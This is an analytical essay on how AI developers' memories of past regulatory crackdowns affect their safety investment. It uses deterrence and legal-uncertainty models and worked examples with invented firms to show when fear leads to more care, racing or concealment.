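# How memory of past regulatory crackdowns changes AI firms' investment in safety

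## What a crackdown can teach a company

Regulatory memory is the lasting effect of past enforcement on what a firm expects regulators to do and on how it acts. It exists wherever a government can fine a company or take its product off the market, and governments can now do both to AI developers. Frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, decide before every release how long to test, how many people to assign to finding faults, and what to tell outsiders about the faults they find. Their expectations of governments influence those decisions, as do competition, reputation and their leaders' convictions. A developer that remembers a punishment, whether its own or a rival's, may spend more on safety, but it may also rush its releases or keep what it knows to itself.

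### Crackdowns, new laws and routine enforcement

A crackdown is a sudden, severe government action against a firm or an industry, such as a ban, a recall order, a large penalty or a wave of prosecutions. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes in its guide to crackdowns that journalists apply the word to almost any new police initiative. The Center defines it more narrowly, as a sudden and dramatic increase in police presence, sanctions and the threat of arrest. The three elements it lists are heightened presence, more severe or more certain sanctions, and publicity, all of which have counterparts in business regulation. Publicity matters most for memory because rivals can learn only from cases they hear about.

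A new law changes what firms must do, usually with notice and for a whole class of firms at once. An example is California's SB 53, a 2025 statute that sets transparency requirements for AI developers' safety plans and incident reports. A crackdown can change what firms expect to happen to them without changing any written rule. An example is the US export control order of June 2026, after which the developer Anthropic disabled its two top models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*).

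Routine enforcement is milder than a crackdown and far more common. Regulators deal with most violations they detect through warnings, demands for repairs and repeated inspections, and they prosecute only a small share, according to Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005), in *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*. In one of their cases, an electroplating company in Denver received 56 warnings over ten years for letting zinc, cadmium and other metals run into the city's sewers. The company was then fined $250,000, and its vice president got twelve months in jail. Other platers might remember the prosecution rather than the routine warnings.

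### Who remembers, and for how long

Suppose a regulator orders a company to withdraw a medical chatbot that told patients to take the wrong doses. If the company doubles its testing of the next chatbot, that is specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the firm that received it. If a rival that no regulator has ever contacted reads the news and doubles its own testing, that is general deterrence.

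Thornton and colleagues describe two ways besides fear that the news could affect Birch. If Birch already intends to test thoroughly, the news reminds it to check whether its staff do. If Birch has been paying for expensive tests and wondering whether competitors who skip them will undercut it, the penalty reassures it that they won't get away with it. Birch may also have tested all along, without knowing of any particular case, because it assumes that regulators inspect and punish. Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004), in *Motivating Management*, call this background effect of sustained inspection and enforcement "implicit general deterrence".

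How long such effects should last is a question that two economists, Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, treat as a game between one long-lived regulator and a series of firms. Each firm decides whether to offend while the regulator decides whether to inspect. Inspecting for one period costs the regulator *c*, and a conviction is worth *y* to it. Starting up after an idle period costs an extra *S*, for hiring specialists and researching the industry. (The US Federal Trade Commission paid start-up costs of this kind in the late 2000s, when it went after large companies over privacy and needed a new forensics laboratory.)

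In a single round of the game, firms offend just often enough to leave the regulator indifferent between inspecting and waiting. The rate of offending is (*c* + *S*)/*y* if everyone knows that the regulator was idle in the last round, and *c*/*y* if everyone knows that it was already inspecting. With invented values of 1 for *c*, 3 for *S* and 10 for *y*, offending falls from 40 percent to 10 percent. Over many rounds, firms cannot see whether the regulator is inspecting, so they infer it from convictions. After a conviction, they know that the regulator has already paid *S* and that continuing to inspect costs it only *c*, so they behave. As time passes without another conviction, they come to doubt that anyone is still inspecting, and offending climbs back to its old level.

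In the model, past convictions have no effect without the start-up cost. If that carries over to real agencies, a case that required the government to build a laboratory and train a team should have a longer-lasting effect than an order that an official could sign without preparation. The effect of most police crackdowns also fades quickly, sometimes before the crackdown is over, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing.

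The model assumes that the regulator convicts only firms that have offended, so no firm has reason to fear punishment for something it did carefully. This assumption limits how far the model's results apply to AI.

### Safety investment and paperwork

Safety investment is the money, staff time and computing power a firm spends, and the delays it accepts, to find and reduce the harm its products may do. In an AI company, it covers red-teaming (trying to provoke dangerous behavior from a model), tests of whether the model could help someone make a weapon, filters, and monitoring. It also includes the weeks when a finished model earns nothing because testers are still working on it. Outsiders see only part of this. They can count safety staff, measure the time between the end of training and release if the company discloses it, note postponed releases, and read published evaluations.

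These signs can mislead. OpenAI at first offered its GPT-5.6 model only to "trusted partners", then launched it to the public on July 9, 2026. The US government had asked for the limit so that it could assess the model's capabilities, according to *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), but the limit could be mistaken for voluntary caution. Outside testing is also hard to interpret. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have been expanding their work with third-party evaluators amid doubts about the science of such tests and the independence of the people who run them.

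Compliance paperwork is what a firm produces to satisfy a rule or a critic without changing the product. A single document often contains both paperwork and safety work. Several developers publish safety frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will add if a model has them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades these documents, and gave one company half marks for its promise to share information with governments and other firms because the wording relied on "may" and "aim to". The company could earn the other half by editing a paragraph, whether or not it then shared anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, with no standardized external audits.

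A practical test of safety spending is whether a bad result could have changed the product or its release date. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that six companies agreed in December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. Hiring an auditor is a safety investment if the auditor can examine an unreleased model and get its release postponed, but it is mostly paperwork if the auditor only confirms that the required documents exist, even if the fee is the same.

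### What a firm may be unsure of

*Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) defines regulatory uncertainty as a lack of clarity over what the rules are or how officials will apply or enforce them. A firm can therefore be unsure what a rule requires, whether anyone will enforce it, or both. A firm that plans years ahead is also unsure whether the rule will last.

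AI developers have reason for all of these. Those that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, commit to modeling the large-scale risks of their most advanced systems with "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Code does not define the phrase and that specialists do not agree on what it means. A developer could hire a large team of risk modelers and still not know whether it had complied.

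Doubt about enforcement comes from regulators' lack of information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem with systems that companies use only internally. To show that a law covers such a system, a regulator needs to know how much computing power went into it, what it can do and what the staff use it for, but the regulator cannot demand those facts until it has shown that the law applies. New York partly solves this problem by requiring large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement and renew it every two years. California's SB 53 has no such register.

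In the fall of 2025, President Trump signed an order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband funding from states with onerous ones. A developer that had organized its testing around a state law could not be sure the law would survive. Firms often postpone investments they cannot reverse while such doubts remain, and building a safety team to comply with a law that may not last is one such investment.

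If a regulator fines a company and publishes detailed reasons, every other firm learns something about what a vague rule requires. But if the regulator used a law that nobody had ever applied to software, those firms also become less sure which other laws might be used against them.

### Caution, racing and opacity

Even without a crackdown, a company may act cautiously by testing more, strengthening safeguards, or delaying or narrowing a release. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers applied heightened safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that further tests would show the models had crossed a danger threshold.

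Racing means releasing models sooner with less testing. Competition is the usual motive, because a company that holds a model back for more tests may lose customers to one that does not. Fear of the government can add to that motive, because a firm that expects a ban next year has a reason to sell as much as it can this year.

A company can be opaque by learning less about its models or by disclosing less of what it learns. Learning less is harder to detect. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that the value of openness depends on what a developer knows about its own models. A company that never runs a test therefore has no results to disclose, even under a strict reporting law. Companies can also keep outsiders from learning about their models. The report cites research finding that terms of service often forbid outside safety research and expose the people who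 do it to bans or legal action.

A company's silence about its training data and test results is weak evidence that a crackdown made it secretive, because companies keep these private to protect trade secrets and security whatever their experience with regulators. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) also lists reasons for companies to disclose information, including the trust of outsiders and the confidence of their own boards. Showing that a crackdown caused secrecy would require evidence of a change, such as a company no longer running or publishing a test that it used to.

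A firm can be cautious, rushed and secretive in the same month. After the order against its medical chatbot, Alder might hold back the replacement for six months of trials. It might also make up the lost income by releasing a coding assistant early, if no rule covers it yet. And its lawyers might advise the engineers to skip a test whose failure Alder would have to report. Alder's safety budget would probably have gone up, but you couldn't tell from the increase whether its products were safer, because that depends on what the skipped test would have found.

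### Two lessons from one punishment

Firms can draw two lessons from a crackdown: that unsafe conduct is punished, and that the government is unpredictable. Both lessons make firms more afraid, but they can have opposite effects on the value of being careful.

Suppose a ban would cost Birch $1 billion, and Birch puts the chance of one at 10 percent if it is careless and 2 percent if it is careful. Being careful then reduces its expected losses by 8 percent of $1 billion, or $80 million. If Alder is punished and Birch concludes that the regulator has begun to catch careless firms, it might raise its estimate for carelessness to 30 percent and leave the other at 2 percent. Being careful would then reduce its expected losses by $280 million. But if Birch concludes that the regulator punishes firms more or less at random, it might put the chances at 30 percent and 25 percent. The reduction would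 then be only $50 million, even though Birch thinks a ban is more likely than it did before.

If Birch believes that bans hit careful companies as well as careless ones, it has a reason to rush its products to market, since it may never recover the sales it loses during each month of testing. If it also suspects that published test results attract officials' attention, it has a reason to disclose less about its testing.

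Which lesson a rival draws depends largely on what it knows of the case. The prosecution in Denver came after 56 warnings, so nobody could easily call it unexpected. Thornton and colleagues studied another case from the same year, in which a steel company agreed to pay a $9 million civil penalty and spend $85 million on new pollution controls, while maintaining that it had broken no environmental law. A competitor who believed the company would have drawn a lesson more about the government than about pollution.

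AI firms may be especially open to the second lesson, because it is hard for them to prove that they are careful. Engineers in some other industries can show that a system meets a numerical standard of reliability, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that computer scientists cannot yet give robust numerical guarantees that an AI model will avoid a particular harmful behavior. Even a well-meaning regulator will sometimes punish the wrong firm if it cannot reliably tell careful developers from careless ones.

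### Why most of the evidence comes from other industries

Crackdowns on frontier AI developers are recent, and there are few developers to study. Thornton and colleagues telephoned 233 facilities in the industries where a penalty had been imposed, but the American agreement on auditors includes only six companies. If two of the six tested more after a crackdown, in a year when their models, their competitors and the law had also changed, it would be very hard to say why. Researchers who want larger samples have to look at power companies, drug makers, banks and factories.

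AI moves faster than those industries. The best AI systems improve markedly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. A single newsletter in July 2026, by Hiscott and colleagues, covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta. A memory of a crackdown that fades over two or three years would therefore span many product launches, and a six-month delay that a chemical plant could tolerate could leave an AI developer well behind its competitors.

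Environmental and AI regulation also differ in who finds the danger first. An environmental inspector can sample the river below a factory, but an AI developer usually knows before any outsider what problems came up during training and how the model did in internal tests, and much of that information never leaves the company. Because researchers can measure discharge, studies of factories can provide good evidence on whether penalties make firms cleaner. They provide much less evidence on whether penalties make firms stop looking for hazards, which could be the more harmful effect in AI, where regulators have few other ways to learn of them.

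## Models of vague rules: when uncertainty raises care and when it lowers it

Birch's incentive to be careful depends on how much it thinks care would lower its chance of a ban. Economists who study law have examined this relationship since at least the 1980s, mostly for accidents and pollution. They found that uncertainty about what a rule requires can make a firm more careful or less careful. The firm may do more than the rule is likely to require, to be safe, or it may decide that the extra care isn't worth the money.

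### Two opposing incentives

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell (1985) use the example of a railroad whose sparks may set fire to neighboring fields. The railroad chooses a level of risk, *x*, which rises if it runs more trains or spends less on equipment that catches sparks. With each extra bit of risk, the railroad's benefit, *B*(*x*), grows by less and the expected damage to the neighbors, *L*(*x*), grows by more. The best level for society, *x*\*, is the point at which a little more risk would add as much expected damage as benefit, so *B*′(*x*\*) = *L*′(*x*\*), where the prime mark means a rate of change.

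The law permits risk up to a limit, *z*. A railroad pays for all the damage it causes if it exceeds the limit, and nothing otherwise. If everyone knows that the limit is *x*\*, the railroad chooses exactly *x*\*. Taking less risk would lower its profit without saving it any damages, and taking more would make it pay more in damages than it gained.

Now let the railroad choose before it knows where a court will put the limit. *F*(*x*) is the probability that the limit turns out to be lower than *x*, which is also the probability that the railroad has to pay. Its expected payoff is

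*B*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)*L*(*x*).

To find out which way the railroad leans, Calfee and Craswell calculate how this payoff changes with a little more risk, starting from the social optimum. The answer is

[1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*) − *F*′(*x*\*)*L*(*x*\*).

The railroad gains by taking more risk than is good for society if the result is positive, and less if it is negative. The second case is overcompliance, in which the railroad tries to stay clear of an uncertain line by taking more care than the rule or the public interest requires.

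The first term comes from the chance of escaping liability. Suppose a little more risk would add $1 million to the expected damage, and the railroad has a 40 percent chance of escaping liability. On average it avoids $400,000 of the extra cost, which tempts it to take the risk. The second term is the gain from lowering the chance of liability. If the railroad would owe $10 million when found liable, and a little more care would cut the chance of that by five percentage points, the care is worth $500,000 to the railroad, on top of the damage it prevents. Here the second term is larger by $100,000, so the railroad is too careful.

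Calfee and Craswell show that doubt can affect how much care the railroad takes even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. They take the case where *x* is the probability of an accident and every accident costs the same. If the possible limits follow a bell curve centered on *x*\*, their condition implies that the railroad leans toward too much care as long as the standard deviation, which measures how widely the limits are spread, is below about 80 percent of *x*\*. With a wider spread it leans toward too little. At the 80 percent mark, the lower tail of the curve extends below zero, so the railroad faces about one chance in ten of liability even if it never causes a spark.

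Vague rules are most likely to lead firms to take too little care when the best policy is to cut the risk almost to nothing. This result is a concern for AI rules aimed at catastrophes, since the tolerable risk of helping someone build a biological weapon is presumably very small.

The same incentives arise if the limit is clear but the court may mismeasure how much risk the railroad took. This may be the more important case for AI. Even if a law stated exactly how often a model may give dangerous answers, developers would still be unsure whether an official test would measure that rate correctly.

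### When the penalty covers only the excess harm

So far, a railroad that is slightly over the limit pays for all its fires, including those it could have caused legally. Under a different rule, it would pay only for the harm beyond what the law allowed. If the limit allows five fires a year and the railroad causes six, it pays for one fire instead of six. Its expected payoff becomes

*B*(*x*) − ∫₀ˣ [*L*(*x*) − *L*(*z*)] *f*(*z*) d*z*,

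where *f*(*z*) describes how likely each possible limit is. At the social optimum, the change in payoff from a little more risk is now just [1 − *F*(*x*\*)]*L*′(*x*\*). This is the first term of the earlier condition, and it can't be negative. The second term has vanished because a railroad that is barely over the limit owes almost nothing, so it gains almost nothing by moving back under. The chance of escaping liability remains, and uncertainty produces only undercompliance.

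Legal scholars disagree about which liability rule is closer to what courts do. FindLaw's reference entry on legal error contrasts Calfee and Craswell, who assume full liability, with Kahan and Grady, who assume that an injurer pays only for harm that the required care would have prevented. The two assumptions lead to very different conclusions. According to the entry, full liability generally leads to too much care unless courts' errors vary a great deal.

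The distinction also affects how large penalties should be. A traditional recommendation is to divide the harm by the chance of punishment, so a firm with a one-in-four chance of being punished would pay four times the harm. Calfee and Craswell find that this formula works for penalties based on the excess harm. For penalties based on the full harm, it always sets the amount too high, and where firms already overcomply, the best penalty is smaller than the harm itself.

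Many crackdowns on products resemble neither rule. A company that has to withdraw a model loses the sales regardless of how far it missed the standard or how much harm the model did. A fixed penalty is the simplest way to represent this.

### A worked example with a fixed penalty

Let Birch choose how much to spend on safety, *s*, in millions of dollars. (More spending means less risk, so *s* runs in the opposite direction from the railroad's *x*.) A regulator will later decide how much spending was enough. If Birch spent less than that, it loses *P*. Birch therefore wants to minimize

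*s* + *P* × (the probability that the standard is higher than *s*).

The possible standards follow a bell curve with an average of 10, and *P* is 50. If Birch knows the standard is exactly 10, it spends 10, because it would lose 50 if it spent nothing.

When Birch is unsure, another dollar of safety spending is worthwhile as long as it cuts the expected penalty by more than a dollar. Birch spends about 14 when the standard deviation is 2, and about 22, more than twice the average standard, when it is 10. When the standard deviation is 20, Birch spends nothing, because the possible standards are so spread out that even the most useful dollar, the one spent as Birch passes 10, cuts the expected penalty by only 99.7 cents. If the penalty rises to 100, the same dollar saves almost two dollars, and Birch spends about 34.

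| Penalty | Standard deviation | Safety spending | Chance of punishment | Spending plus expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 50 | 2 | 14.3 | 2% | 15.1 |
| 50 | 10 | 21.8 | 12% | 27.7 |
| 50 | 20 | 0 | 69% | 34.6 |
| 100 | 10 | 26.6 | 5% | 31.4 |
| 100 | 20 | 33.5 | 12% | 45.5 |

Spending drops to zero abruptly. With the penalty at 50 and a standard deviation of 19, Birch would still spend about 16. At 19.5 it would spend nothing, because the cheapest plan is then to save the money and hope that the regulator is lenient. A small loss of confidence in the regulator could therefore cause a large drop in care.

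### Severity and arbitrariness

Suppose Birch starts with a penalty *P* of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, then watches the government punish Alder. If it learns only that punishments are harsher than it thought, *P* might double, and its safety spending would rise from about 22 to about 27. If it learns only that the regulator's standard is harder to predict than it thought, the standard deviation might double, and its spending would fall to zero. Memories of severity and arbitrariness can therefore have opposite effects on safety spending, even when they come from the same case.

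In these terms, the prosecution of the Denver electroplating company would mostly have raised *P* for other platers, while an unexpected order under a law not previously applied to software would be more likely to widen the spread.

A little arbitrariness raises spending, though, as the first rows of the table show. And if the penalty and the standard deviation both double, Birch spends about 34, more than it did before the crackdown. In this example, Birch gives up only when the penalty is less than about two and a half times the standard deviation. A government that is both harsh and erratic might therefore get a lot of safety spending, much of it from firms that don't know how much is enough.

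Birch might also learn that the regulator demands more than anyone had assumed. With the penalty at 50 and the standard deviation at 10, Birch spends about 32 if the average standard rises from 10 to 20. If the average rises to 35, meeting the standard with any confidence costs more than the penalty, so Birch spends nothing.

These results rest on strong assumptions, some of which probably fail for AI developers. The penalty is Birch's only reason to spend anything, so "zero" is best read as no more than it would have spent anyway for its customers and its conscience. Birch also cares only about its average outcome. Calfee and Craswell argue that a firm that dislikes risk will lean further toward overcompliance when it could be liable for the full harm. This may apply to a developer that gets most of its revenue from one AI model. However, a start-up that would be bankrupted by a fine of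 20 has little reason to care whether the fine is 50 or 100.

The example also assumes that the size of the penalty doesn't affect the chance of punishment, but a regulator may hesitate to impose a very large penalty in a doubtful case. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (2015) models this possibility. If the law is unclear, higher fines may make people less willing to punish, which offsets some of the added deterrence. Doubling *P* might then raise Birch's spending by less than the table shows.

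Finally, Birch can respond only by spending more or less on safety, and the regulator sees exactly what it spends. Real firms can also hide problems or rush a product out before the rules tighten.

### Why a firm might prefer a stricter rule

The last column of the table shows what uncertainty costs Birch. With a penalty of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, its safety spending and expected penalties total 27.7. A clear rule requiring it to spend 25 would save it 2.7 overall, even though it would spend about 3 more on safety than it does now. With a standard deviation of 20, a clear rule of 30 would raise its safety spending from nothing to 30 and still save it 4.6 overall.

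Baker and Raskolnikov's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* explains why preferences like this may be common, using the example of a small livestock farm under the US Clean Water Act. The farm faces much heavier regulation if officials decide that it is a "significant contributor" of pollutants. It chooses how much of its animals' waste to capture in a lagoon without knowing whether officials will consider 25, 50, or 90 percent enough.

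Baker and Raskolnikov assume that enforcement is targeted: the regulator is more likely to pursue a violation the further the firm falls short of the legal standard, perhaps because large violations are easier to prove or bring larger penalties. Suppose the farm captures half its waste. If the standard turns out to be 55 percent, officials may not pursue the violation, but at 90 percent they probably will. If the standard is 10 percent, the farm gets no reward for exceeding it by 40 points. A wider range of possible standards makes both large shortfalls and large margins more likely. Since only the shortfalls affect the farm, its expected loss rises, and adjusting how much waste it captures recovers little of that loss.

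For this reason, they find it unsurprising that large, well-advised corporations lobby for clearer rules and will accept less favorable ones to get them. The result also holds if every violator is punished but penalties rise with the size of the shortfall. Without either feature, more uncertainty can hurt a firm or help it. With a penalty of 50, for example, Birch's costs rise to 34.6 when the standard deviation is 20, then fall to about 30 when it is 40. They fall because the regulator becomes more likely to set a standard so low that Birch passes without spending anything.

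Baker and Raskolnikov's model implies that a firm that cares only about averages loses nothing if a crackdown makes the size of fines less predictable without changing the average fine. The firm does lose if the crackdown makes the rule itself less predictable. A regulator's explanation of what a punished company did wrong may therefore be worth more to AI developers than a published schedule of fines.

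The preference for clarity reverses when a firm needs advance permission from a cautious regulator that approves only proposals that clear the standard comfortably. A proposal that falls far short is refused just like one that narrowly fails. More uncertainty therefore does the applicant little harm if the standard turns out to be strict, and it raises the chance that the standard turns out to be low. If governments had to approve AI models before release, developers might have less interest in precise rules than they do when punishment comes afterward.

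Baker and Raskolnikov measure how well off firms are, not how careful they are. *Probabilistic Compliance* covers both and argues that lower uncertainty tends to produce more compliant positions and larger private gains. There is still reason to be wary when an industry asks for clarity. In *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, Muchmore (2016) points out that arguments for legal certainty usually favor some groups over others and often hide a dispute about who should gain and who should lose.

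### Vague standards in the laboratory

*Behavior Under Vague Standards* (Hoeppner and Lyhs, 2016) tested the theory fairly directly, using a laboratory experiment at the University of Jena to examine whether people behave better or worse when a legal standard is more variable. Participants chose a level of activity by moving a slider and saw the payoffs for every position in numbers and on a graph. The experimenters set the standard and varied how unpredictable it was. As with the railroad's *x*, a higher level of activity meant less care.

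The response was U-shaped. Participants overcomplied only when the standard's variability was low, choosing less activity than was best for the group. As variability increased further, they chose too much activity.

This roughly matches Birch's response, in which care rises at first and then falls. But with a penalty of 50, Birch overcomplies until the standard deviation is almost twice the average standard, whereas the participants stopped much sooner relative to the range that Hoeppner and Lyhs tested. Birch also drops abruptly from substantial spending to none, while compliant choices in the laboratory declined gradually. One would expect a gradual decline from a group of people who give up at different points, and an industry made up of different companies might behave the same way.

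Hoeppner and Lyhs also found that even the smallest amount of variability made individual choices so erratic that the standard no longer coordinated behavior, which the model doesn't predict. In the worked example, a small doubt moves every firm slightly in the same direction. If real firms respond in different directions instead, some will cut their testing while others double it, and an industry average would hide both changes.

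It is hard to judge how far the experiment applies to AI companies. Its participants knew the payoff for every choice, whereas a developer has to guess the odds and size of a penalty from a few past cases. The decision is also usually made by a committee rather than one person. Misjudging the odds could raise or lower the point at which the developer gives up.

Some committee members also have their own interests to protect. *Defensive behavior in principal-agent relationships*, a doctoral thesis from Jena, examines people who make worse decisions for those they represent in order to be surer of meeting a vague standard. In its experiments, this behavior was very sensitive to vagueness and hard to eliminate, and reducing the uncertainty or the financial liability didn't always help. Similarly, a lawyer or safety manager at an AI company who expects to be blamed for a violation might demand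 more caution than suits the owners. That caution could include useful testing as well as mere paperwork.

### The argument for some vagueness

A firm facing a precise rule knows the least it can get away with. If the law requires 10, Birch spends 10, even if its engineers know that 20 would be better. With moderate doubt about what the law requires, it spends 22. Vagueness can therefore be useful when the regulator knows less than the firm about good safety work, as is often the case in AI. An exact list of required tests could be out of date within a year, whereas a duty to take reasonable care would apply to new dangers without an amendment.

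The worked example also shows the weakness of this argument. A regulator that wanted Birch to spend 22 could require 22, and Birch would save almost 6 in expected penalties. A vague rule does better only if the regulator can't work out the right number or can't get it into law. The regulator must also keep firms' uncertainty within the range that raises care, although it can't observe what firms believe. The Jena results suggest this range may be narrow.

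Calfee and Craswell describe a way to remove the distortion without clarifying the standard. The government would charge firms that exceed the limit for the excess harm, and pay firms that stay below it for the harm they avoided. A firm would then gain the full social value of any extra care wherever the limit turned out to be, so uncertainty about the limit would no longer distort its choices. This would be expensive because every firm would have to come to court to pay or collect, including those nobody suspects of exceeding the limit.

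Muchmore argues that a steady, moderate amount of legal uncertainty is probably better than large swings between certainty and uncertainty. A crackdown can cause such a swing. Developers may be confident before it that nobody will enforce a vague duty, and have no idea the day after what would satisfy the regulator. In the worked example, this swing could take a firm from too little care to none, skipping the range where uncertainty makes it more careful.

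## Models of waiting, racing and hiding

A firm that fears punishment can spend more or less on safety, but it can also delay the spending until the rules are settled, act before a new law arrives, hide its problems, or avoid finding them. Its best choice also depends on how competitors and customers deal with the same hazards. Economists have modeled all of these responses, mostly for industries other than AI. In most of the models, a small change in the assumptions determines whether fear makes the firm more or less careful.

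### Waiting for the rules to settle

Suppose Birch, the invented AI developer, is considering building a $10 million testing laboratory to comply with a new state law. A court will decide in a year whether the law stands, and Birch thinks the chances are even. If the law stands, the laboratory will save Birch $24 million in penalties, $4 million of it in the first year. If the court strikes the law down, the laboratory will be worthless.

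Building now gains Birch $2 million on average (half of 24, minus 10). If Birch instead waits for the ruling and builds only if the law stands, it gives up the first year's savings but gains $5 million on average (half of the difference between 20 and 10). So Birch should wait, even though building now would be profitable.

Economists call the ability to delay an investment a real option, because it resembles a financial option to buy a share later at a fixed price. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Waiting has value if the firm can't get its money back and expects to learn something useful in the meantime. Birch should build now if it could resell the laboratory for more than $6 million, or if more than $10 million of the $24 million in penalties would fall in the first year. Legal doubt should therefore delay a purpose-built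 laboratory more than it delays tests that a developer can run on rented computers and stop next month.

The same logic can lead a firm to delay a risky product. Suppose a launch would cost Birch $40 million in marketing and customer support. The product would earn $100 million if the government doesn't ban it and nothing if it does. The odds are again even, and Birch will learn the outcome in a year. Launching now is worth $10 million on average. If waiting would reduce revenue by $20 million, waiting is worth $20 million on average, because Birch would spend the $40 million only if there were no ban. Birch therefore waits. But if competitors would take so much of the market that Birch could earn only $40 million later, waiting is worth nothing and Birch launches now.

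Developers pay much of a model's cost during training, before its release. If the launch itself costs only $10 million, launching now is worth $40 million and waiting is worth $35 million. Fear of a ban might therefore make a developer hesitate before a training run but hurry to launch once the run is over. The worst case for safety is when a firm can easily postpone a laboratory but would lose too much by holding back a finished model.

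A crackdown makes waiting more attractive if it leads firms to expect further changes. But if the regulator settles a disputed question and explains its reasons, firms have less reason to wait.

### Acting before the law does

Firms sometimes take precautions early to persuade people that a law is unnecessary. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats lawmaking as a kind of market entry that firms can deter. Consumers who want a law have to organize and lobby for it, which is costly. If polluting firms voluntarily clean up enough, a law would add too little to justify the campaign.

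Suppose a law requiring AI developers to test their models would be worth $30 million to the public and cost the developers $25 million, and a campaign for it would cost $12 million. If the developers do nothing, the campaign is worthwhile. If they volunteer enough testing to give the public $18 million of the benefit, the law would add only $12 million, which is what the campaign would cost, so nobody gains by campaigning. The developers might manage this for $13 million instead of $25 million. The public ends up with $18 million either way, because getting the law's $30 million benefit would require spending $12 million on the campaign.

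Voluntary safety work can prevent a law only if campaigning for the law is neither too expensive nor too cheap. If a campaign cost $35 million, the developers would have no reason to volunteer anything, because they would face no threat. If it cost nothing, they could prevent the law only by providing its full benefit themselves. Between these extremes, the developers have to do more as campaigning gets cheaper. A crackdown may make campaigning cheaper, since the public has already heard about the danger. This should increase voluntary safety work unless firms conclude that a law is coming whatever they do. Each firm would also prefer to leave the work to the others.

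Maxwell and colleagues found some evidence for this in data on toxic chemicals, which showed that firms reduced their releases when the threat of regulation grew. The researchers measured the threat by membership in conservation groups, which is indirect because members may also pressure firms as customers and neighbors.

Firms may join a voluntary agreement without fearing a law. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) examines agreements in which a government offers modest technical help and good publicity to firms that meet environmental goals. In Lyon's model, these agreements may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out an environmental tax, whereas earlier papers treated them as a cheap way to preempt inefficient regulation. The December 2026 agreement by six AI companies to hire outside auditors could fit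 either account.

Expecting a stricter rule can also lead a firm to rush a release. Suppose Birch has a finished model that would earn $10 million a month, and four more months of tests would prevent $50 million in expected losses from accidents. The delay costs $40 million, so Birch runs the tests. Now suppose a rule will take effect during those four months and require a six-month review of any model not yet on sale. Testing would then cost Birch ten months of sales, or $100 million, so it releases the model without the extra tests.

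Birch skips the tests if it thinks the chance that the rule is coming is more than one in six, and memories of a sudden ban could easily push its estimate that high. The incentive to skip them disappears if models already on sale would have to come off the market for the same review, because Birch would gain nothing by launching before the deadline.

### Paying to hide

Higher penalties encourage care, but they also encourage those who still commit violations to spend more on not getting caught. Sanchirico (2006), in the law review article *Detection Avoidance*, argues that theories of law enforcement had largely ignored this second effect.

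Suppose Birch discovers a fault in a model it has already released. Repairing the fault would cost $20 million. If Birch does nothing, the regulator has a 50 percent chance of finding the fault. For $6 million, Birch can hide it and cut that chance to 10 percent. The table shows the average cost of each choice, in millions of dollars.

| Penalty | Do nothing | Hide the fault | Repair the fault | Cheapest choice |
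|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 20 | Do nothing |
| 50 | 25 | 11 | 20 | Hide |
| 100 | 50 | 16 | 20 | Hide |
| 200 | 100 | 26 | 20 | Repair |

If Birch couldn't hide the fault, it would repair it once the penalty exceeded 40. Because it can hide the fault, the penalty has to exceed 140 before Birch will repair it. A regulator that raised the penalty from 10 to 100 would find 80 percent fewer faults and might think the policy was working, although firms like Birch had repaired nothing.

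Even so, Sanchirico shows that a higher penalty makes a violation less attractive if the only question is whether to commit it. A rational firm already hides up to the point where another dollar spent on hiding saves it only a dollar in expected penalties, so hiding a little more can't cancel out an increase in the penalty. In the table, the cheapest way to leave the fault unrepaired costs 5, 11, 16 and then 26.

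Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit*, model a factory that supplies a well-known brand. The factory can work to prevent harm to its workers and the environment, or it can hide information from the brand's auditors. Under some conditions, more auditing leads the factory to hide more and do less to prevent harm.

For example, suppose Birch chooses what share of its model's faults to remove, *x*, at a cost of 25*x*². Its expected penalty is 30 if it removes none and falls in proportion to the share removed. Birch does best by removing 60 percent, for a total cost of 21. It could also pay 16 to conceal the remaining faults, which would cut the expected penalty by four-fifths, but it chooses not to because its total cost would then be at least 21.6.

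Suppose that more frequent inspections raise the expected penalty for removing no faults by a third, from 30 to 40. Without concealment, Birch would remove 80 percent of its faults at a total cost of 24. With concealment, the total is 23.4, so Birch hides. Once it has paid to hide, each remaining fault carries little risk, so it removes only 16 percent of its faults, almost three-quarters fewer than before inspections increased.

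*Supplier Evasion of a Buyer's Audit* shows that this result occurs whenever the supplier's attempts to hide information are likely to succeed. Penalties for causing harm, or for trying to deceive an auditor, may then backfire too. Paying the supplier less can make it more careful, presumably because it has less reason to lie to keep a less profitable contract. The result reverses if hiding usually fails, but hiding probably fails less often in AI than in industries where inspectors can measure pollution themselves.

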